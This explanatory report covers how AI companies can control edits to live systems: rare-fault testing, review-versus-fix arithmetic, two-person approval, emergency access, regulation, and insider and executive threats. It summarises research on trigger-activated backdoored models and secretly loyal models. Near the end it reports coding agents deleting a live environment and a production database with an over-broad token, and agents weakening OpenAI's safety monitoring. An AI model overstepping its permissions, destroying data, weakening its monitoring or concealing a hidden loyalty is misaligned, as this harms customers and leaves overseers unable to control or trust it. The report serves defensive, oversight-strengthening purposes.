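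The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question do not meet these conditions. Asking many different questions once each can also mislead, because a model's answer to the same question varies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to the model Llama-3.1-8B. When it answered each request once, at its most predictable setting, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal variation, it complied at least once for 74% of them.

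Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by steering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, counting those answers, and then correcting for the steering. With 500 samples they could estimate risks of about one in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer and extrapolated from the questions with the highest probabilities. From 900 questions they forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

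A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it could be enough to stop a bad release. A company would have to build both methods before the emergency. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also assume that the test questions come from the same mix as the real ones, which is often untrue.

### Tests aimed at the wrong subject

If a fault appears only in conversations about one subject, tests on other subjects will never find it, however many are run. Suppose a bad edit spoils one in ten replies about medicines, and medicines come up in 1% of conversations. The fault then appears once in 1,000 replies overall, so a tester who samples all conversations at random needs 2,995 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who knows to ask about medicines needs only 29.

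Standard safety tests may miss harmful behavior. Many of them measure whether a model refuses openly harmful requests, and Betley's fine-tuned models mostly still did. Rao and colleagues ran one of these tests on their own fine-tuned model and saw no strong sign of trouble, even though the model was giving harmful answers to innocent questions. Betley and colleagues also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. Testers who did not know the trigger could easily pass such a model.

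Companies can reduce the problem by testing with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took recent conversations, removed the old model's replies and had the new model write its own. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after GPT-5.4's release, the replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

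This method suits emergencies because the test conversations already exist and nobody has to guess which subject to test. It works less well for models that use tools, since the files and websites in an old conversation may have changed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, adds that some faults appear only after release, however much testing a company does.

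A staged release lets developers look for those faults while few people are exposed. At ten million replies a day, 1% of users receive about 4,200 replies an hour, so 43 minutes would supply the 2,995 replies needed to find a one-in-1,000 fault. Those users would get about three bad answers in that time. Unless somebody examines the replies during those 43 minutes, the staged release would only delay the fault reaching everyone else.

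### Whether to fix first or review first

When a fault is already hurting people, waiting for a review also causes harm. A simple rule can compare that harm with the harm risked by skipping the review. The rule and its example values were invented for illustration, and plants and AI companies are not known to use it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm per hour from the existing fault | 100 |
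| T | Hours the review takes | 6 |
| q | Chance that the fix is bad | 0.15 |
| c | Chance that the review would catch a bad fix | 0.6 |
| b | Harm per hour from a bad fix | 2,000 |
| D | Hours to detect and undo a bad fix | 4 or 1 |
| L | Harm from a bad fix that nobody can undo | 0 |

Waiting costs hT, the harm that the existing fault does during the review. Fixing first risks qc(bD + L), the harm from bad fixes that the review would have stopped. Bad fixes that the review would have missed do not count, because they would go ahead either way. Fixing first is therefore better when

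hT > qc(bD + L)

In the example, the loss from waiting is 600. If a bad fix takes four hours to detect and undo, the loss from fixing first is 720, so waiting is better. If it takes one hour, the loss is 180, and fixing first is clearly better. The break-even point is three hours and 20 minutes. The 0.15 used for q is at the low end of the range that researchers found for operating-system fixes. Nobody has measured c well.

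The better choice depends most on how many bad fixes the review catches and whether a bad fix does permanent harm. If hurried reviewers would catch only 30% of bad fixes, fixing first is better even when staff would need four hours to undo a bad one, because such a weak review is not worth much delay. If a bad fix would also do permanent harm of 10,000, waiting is better even when staff could undo the fix within an hour (600 against 1,080).

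The rule also shows the value of reviewing an emergency change promptly. A bad fix that monitoring misses stays in place until the after-the-fact review. If that review happens two weeks later, D is 336 hours and the expected cost of fixing first rises from 720 to about 60,000. An expiry date also limits D, provided that somebody removes or reviews the change when the date arrives.

A third option, often available, is to stop the system or roll it back during the review. The resulting harm is sT, where s is the harm per hour from doing without the system or using the old version. If s is 20, the harm is 120, which is less than for either of the other choices in the example. If people depend on the system and s is 150, the harm is 900, which is more than for either of them. Stopping can also create new risks, as at a nuclear reactor, which still needs cooling after shutdown.

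### The rule at Flixborough and in a chatbot

Nypro had already taken the third option, since its plant was shut down when the managers chose the bypass. If h counts only danger to people, it was therefore zero, and any chance of a bad fix was a reason to wait. Including lost production in h hardly changes the answer. The pipe's failure killed 28 people, so even a 1% chance of a fatal flaw that a review would catch meant an expected loss of 0.28 lives, which far outweighs a few days' output.

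The managers would not have accepted that 1%. They thought of the bypass as routine plumbing, so they would have set q near zero and, under the rule, gone ahead. People in a hurry should therefore estimate q from records of earlier fixes, not from the proposer's confidence in this one.

A chatbot that sends ten million replies a day, with a fault that spoils one in 1,000, produces about 417 bad replies an hour, or 2,500 during a six-hour review. A bad prompt fix might spoil one reply in 100, or about 4,167 an hour. With q and c as before, applying the fix before review adds an average of 375 bad replies for every hour that a bad fix would last. This is the better choice if the company can detect and undo a bad fix within six hours and 40 minutes.

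Few of the measured recovery times are that short. If recovery took four days, as it did when Anthropic removed its word limits, fixing first would produce 36,000 bad replies, compared with 2,500 for waiting. A team watching a new hotfix should notice trouble sooner than one watching a routine release, but it would have to notice much sooner for fixing first to produce fewer bad replies.

Some chatbot faults call for stopping at once. When Grok's account on X began praising Hitler in July 2025, h was large and s was tiny, because switching off its public replies, as xAI eventually did, deprived users of very little. For a proposed change to filters or permissions, L is large, so waiting will usually be right unless the existing fault is very serious.

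### How far plant rules carry over

The most obvious difference between plant changes and AI changes is speed. Nypro needed nearly two days to build and fit its bypass pipe at Flixborough, so another day of review would have been a moderate addition. A six-hour review of a prompt edit can take far longer than the edit itself, so staff will be more tempted to skip it. But AI companies can also test much faster. A company can collect 3,000 replies from an edited chatbot in minutes, whereas nobody could have built 3,000 copies of the Flixborough bypass to see how many broke. This is a good reason to keep automated tests always ready and to run them before releasing a change.

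AI changes are usually easier to reverse than plant changes, which lowers D and sometimes L. Plants require the same assessment for a temporary change as for a permanent one. That rule is therefore too strict for an edit to a chatbot's tone, but not for a change to filters, logs or tool permissions.

A bad pipe threatens one site and its neighbours, while a bad prompt can reach every user at once. A fault too rare to appear in testing may therefore still appear thousands of times a day. However, an AI company can give a change to 1% of its users first, whereas a plant cannot find out whether a new bypass will hold at full pressure by sending 1% of its cyclohexane through it.

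The most important difference between chemical plants and AI systems is how well people understand the ways they fail. Reviewers of a chemical plant can ask what happens if the pressure rises, and an engineer can calculate the answer. Nobody can yet calculate from the wording of a prompt line whether it will make a model worse at programming. Li and colleagues found that damage is worst near the training examples, but this predicts only roughly where a fine-tuned model will misbehave.

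A hazard study on paper will therefore catch fewer bad changes to an AI system than to a plant, and c will be low unless reviewers also run the edited system. Plant rules on recording a change, limiting its duration and reviewing it afterwards don't require anyone to predict how the change will fail, so they can be applied to AI with little alteration. They may be even more useful there, because more of the faults will appear only after release.

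## Controls on who may change a live AI system

A rule that staff must review and record every change is of little use if one person can ignore it. xAI had a review process for Grok's prompts in May 2025, and someone got around it. AI companies can enforce such rules better than most plants can, because they can set a server to reject prompt changes that nobody has approved. At Flixborough, cyclohexane could flow through the pipe whether or not anyone had signed a form for it.

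The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. Control CM-3 covers how an organization reviews changes to a computer system, and CM-5 covers who can make them. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces NIST's text in *Configuration Management (CM)* and marks the controls it requires for those services. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company controlled changes to its own software as of May 2024. Borg runs Google's programs in its data centres, and Binary Authorization checks each program before Borg starts it.

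### One prompt edit, from screen to users

Suppose an engineer wants to add a line to a chatbot's system prompt asking for shorter answers. The engineer can propose the edit in a shared code repository but cannot release it to the servers, because the company gives those two permissions to different accounts. CM-5 requires restrictions of this kind. One of its enhancements, which are additions to the basic control, also limits privileges on the live system and requires regular review of who has them. If forty people can suggest wording but only two of them can release it, someone who steals a password will usually be able to suggest a bad edit but not publish it.

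A colleague then reads the edit and approves it. Google requires at least one engineer other than the author to approve changes to most of its source code. The approval has to apply to the exact text, or the author could get a harmless line approved and then alter it. Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even a comma is changed. An altered prompt has a new hash, so the old approval no longer covers it.

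NIST calls two-person approval "dual authorization" and lists it as an enhancement to CM-5. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces NIST's discussion of the enhancement, which calls for two people qualified to tell whether the change is correct and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. FedRAMP does not require dual authorization in any of its classes. In the strictest class, a company must automatically block changes until it has the "designated approvals", but that control does not require the approver to be someone other than the author. A separate NIST control covers the division of duties in general. A company's FedRAMP approval is therefore weak evidence that two people check each prompt edit.

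NIST also lets each organization choose which parts of its system need dual authorization. An AI company could require it for model weights but not for prompts and filter settings, which staff can change much faster.

After approval, a build program packages the new version and signs a certificate recording which source files it used. Google runs this program in an environment that its employees cannot tamper with. When someone tries to start the package, Borg checks that it meets the policy for that service before issuing the cryptographic credentials it needs to communicate with other services. The check applies even to employees otherwise entitled to release software. Google Cloud reports that Borg launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, so nobody could do these checks by hand.

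Google requires the same review for settings as for code. This is essential for a chatbot, because its prompt is usually a setting. If the servers read the prompt from a database that an administrator can edit directly, code review will not protect the prompt. A server could calculate the hash of each prompt it loads and reject any prompt whose hash is not on the approved list.

The system should also log the text of the edit and who wrote, approved and released it. Logs help investigators only if the people who make changes cannot rewrite the logs. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. An administrator with full control could still rebuild the whole chain, so another team should keep a copy of the log. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* says the purpose of such records is to support action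 after an organization discovers an unauthorized change.

Somebody still has to detect an unauthorized change. Google checks running programs against their policies at least once a day and notifies the owners of any that do not comply. A daily check is too slow for a prompt, because a check at a random time each day has only a one in four chance of catching an unauthorized edit that is live for six hours. A prompt is short enough to check every minute. The alert should go to someone who could not have made the edit.

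| What goes wrong | What should stop or reveal it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer releases a line nobody else has read | Two-person approval | The second person approves without reading |
| Someone alters the text after approval | Hash check on the server | The same person can edit the approved list |
| An administrator edits the live prompt | Alert when live and approved texts differ | The alert goes only to that administrator |
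| A code update restores old instructions | Check on all the instructions the model receives | The check covers only the prompt file |
| An approved line makes answers worse | Tests and staged release | The tests cover the wrong subjects |

The last row shows the main limit of access controls. They don't stop changes the company has authorized, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's flattering update. The second-to-last row resembles Grok's failure in July 2025. Checking everything the model receives is harder than checking one file because the instructions may include details that vary, such as the date or a user's preferences, but a company can approve the fixed parts and the rules for filling in the rest.

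Google also allows looser policies for services without access to sensitive data, and a few services have approved exemptions. Google says that human review before release does not suit some work, such as repeated experiments in developing machine learning code, and that it uses other controls for that work. It does not describe those controls or say whether prompts for its Gemini models go through Binary Authorization.

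### Emergency access

A strict block can prevent an urgent repair, and the blocking software can break. Google therefore lets a developer override the block with an emergency flag, which it intends only as a last resort. The developer must give a reason. The system then saves a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

The daily check also looks for software that developers released this way, so its owners should get another notice. But Google mentions no expiry date or review deadline for it, so owners could perhaps ignore the notices for months. Nuclear plants have a similar problem with reviews due "as soon as possible".

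A stricter design would have separate time limits for the permission and the edit. The times in this example are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 02:00 | The engineer on duty opens emergency access and types a reason; the security team and the prompt's owners are alerted immediately |
| 02:10 | The edit goes live, and the log saves its exact text |
| 03:00 | The permission expires, so the engineer can make no more edits, but this one stays |
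| 10:00 | Two colleagues who did not make the edit start the full review |
| 22:00 | If they have not finished, the system warns the owners and their manager |
| Tuesday 02:00 | If nobody has approved the edit, it expires |

Only trained staff on the current duty list should be able to open emergency access. A company with enough staff could also ask a second person to confirm the edit within a few minutes of its release. This check would be weaker than approval beforehand, but it would quickly catch a typing error or a dishonest excuse for the edit.

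When the edit expires at 02:00 on Tuesday, the right action depends on what the edit did. If it changed the bot's tone, the server can restore the last approved prompt. If it stopped the bot from giving out dangerous instructions, restoring that prompt would let the bot give them out again while most of the staff were asleep. The engineer should therefore specify a safe fallback when making the edit, such as switching off the affected feature. Someone should also watch the system when the edit expires, because removing a temporary change can expose an unknown fault, as the removal of Anthropic's workaround did in August 2025.

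If reviewers need more time, a second person should be able to grant a short extension with a written reason, but the edit must not stay in place just because everyone forgot about it. Managers should also count how often staff use emergency access. If they use it every week, the ordinary route is probably too slow.

### What developers promise and what the law requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is the company's current framework for managing severe risks from its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an analysis of the first edition of version 3, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's security must now protect against insiders. Anthropic also recommends that all developers guard against insiders, including their chief executives. But Mowshowitz notes that the policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from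 what it would like every developer to be required to do, so this recommendation does not necessarily commit Anthropic to guarding against its own chief executive.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic also aims to keep comprehensive records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for insider threats. Such records could reveal an unapproved change even if the person who made it had all the necessary permissions. Anthropic had not yet achieved this when it announced the goal, and a company may take years to log everything.

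Anthropic has arranged for outside reviewers to see its risk reports with little or no redaction and criticize them in public. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can also request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. These reviewers examine the company's case that its risks are acceptable, which is different from testing whether an engineer can publish an unapproved prompt. Companies can also be wrong about their own controls, as Anthropic was about the filters that were off for its contractors for eleven months. An outside tester could check whether unapproved prompt changes are blocked by trying to release a harmless, unapproved line from an ordinary engineer's account.

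The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice describes one way to meet them. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the code's security duties cover insider risks and require protection against unauthorized release, access or theft throughout a model's life. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), the evaluation group METR's template based on the code, includes limits on unmonitored internal access to model weights. The template exempts models weaker than one anybody can download.

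The code plainly covers unauthorized changes to a model's weights, but it is much less clear about prompts. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models that pose "systemic risk", and it covers the models, "not AI systems". Adding a political instruction to a chatbot's prompt may change only the system around the model, although providers are supposed to consider that system when they assess the model's risks.

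Few companies are subject to these duties. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. The code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with the Act in another way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the European Commission could begin to demand information and access to models. Those powers would allow outside verification only if the Commission used them.

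California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification by people inside or outside the company. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law requires two people to approve a prompt edit. Under the California law, however, a developer that includes such a rule in its framework must follow it. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, as the US chemical rule does.

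### An executive who can overrule the controls

Two-person approval works well against an ordinary employee acting alone, but a founder may be able to order a subordinate to approve an edit, dismiss anyone who refuses, or have the approval requirement removed. Google also requires code review for changes to its release policies, so nobody can quietly exempt their own service. This stops an executive from acting alone in secret, but it doesn't stop them from ordering others to approve a change.

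Even so, the executive then has to involve somebody else, who may refuse, keep a record or tell the board. This is an improvement on letting an owner edit the prompt alone, possibly without leaving a trace.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the danger of such coups will grow as AI becomes more capable. They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and employees to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse. If AI does their work, whoever controls the AI needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

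A company leader could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to appear to serve the public while advancing the leader's interests. If the model then helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might eventually buy one of those successors for its army, even though nobody there had chosen to be loyal to the leader. Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most important insider threat, because executives may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them.

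The report argues that this could happen, but does not estimate how many leaders would try. Researchers have built demonstration models with hidden behaviour, which supports one step of the argument. The later steps, in which a loyalty survives several generations and military testing, are more speculative. But the security measures the report recommends would also help against a rogue employee or a stolen password, so a company has reason to adopt them even if it does not expect a coup.

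Davidson and colleagues recommend that different teams write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn them into training data and train the model, which would make it much harder for someone on just one team to insert a secret loyalty. Several people should review all code used in development. Right after training, staff should take a digital fingerprint of the weights, such as a hash, store copies of it in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match. This would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already there. Auditors need to see the training data and code to look for one. Access to a version of the model without safeguards should require several people's permission, or at least go through a logged channel.

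The report acknowledges several objections. Many of the measures would slow research, and a court could demand a company's logs and use them as evidence against it. Publishing details of models and safeguards could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the technology, so the report suggests sharing sensitive details with trusted outsiders, including independent auditors who can check that the company's redactions are justified. Two people could also conspire to write and approve bad code, and a determined leader could remove most of the controls. Davidson and colleagues reply that removing some controls, such as terms in government contracts, would require other parties' consent, and that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

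The objection that approval takes too much time is much stronger for research than for live prompts. If a company makes 20 prompt edits a week and a colleague spends 15 minutes checking each, the checks take five hours a week. Researchers may fine-tune models many times a day, and any of those runs could remove a model's safeguards, so requiring separate approval for each would be a serious burden.

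A second approver can also slow the response to an incident. If a fault produces 417 bad replies an hour, as in the earlier chatbot example, a ten-minute wait for approval adds about 70 bad replies. That is usually acceptable, and emergency access can cover the cases where it is not. But an executive could then claim an emergency to avoid the second approval, so notices of emergency edits at an AI company should also go to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member or an outside auditor.

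### AI agents that change live systems

AI agents can now make many of these changes. In December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption involving a coding agent called Kiro. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let Kiro change a system customers use to track their costs, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company gave AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not obtained the second person's approval that such changes normally need.

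Amazon blamed a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. This account is compatible with the employees', because an over-broad permission may do no harm for years while a careful person holds it, then cause an outage when an agent uses it. Amazon afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered agents.

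It is less clear whether Amazon tightened its rules again in March 2026, after several failures of its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, with a promise of "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page.

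The following month, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which serves car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a separate test environment. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the stored data. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account.

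Railway's website let people undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted data at once. Railway recovered the database and then extended the 48-hour delay to that interface so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip" (Railway, 2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups.

A 48-hour delay before deletions become final limits the damage without requiring anyone's approval. It works only if someone notices the deletion in time. A deletion made at six on a Friday evening becomes final at six on Sunday, so a company might prefer to count only working days. A delay also can't undo sending an email or publishing a password, so an agent should need permission before doing either.

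Agents also complicate two-person approval. If an engineer asks an agent to write an edit and then approves it, the log shows an author and a different approver, but only one person has looked at the change. The company should count an agent and its user as one party and require a second person to approve the change. It should also give each agent its own account with narrow permissions, so that the agent cannot use its user's access and investigators can tell which of them acted.

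Asking people to approve every step is not enough. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The answers were self-reported, and the survey did not measure the resulting harm. Still, someone who sees a hundred approval requests a day will probably stop reading them. It is safer to confine the agent to a sandbox, where its commands can reach only certain files and systems, and to require approval only for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

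In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. An agent should therefore have no permission to change the logs, alerts or approval settings that apply to it, even if its user has that permission.
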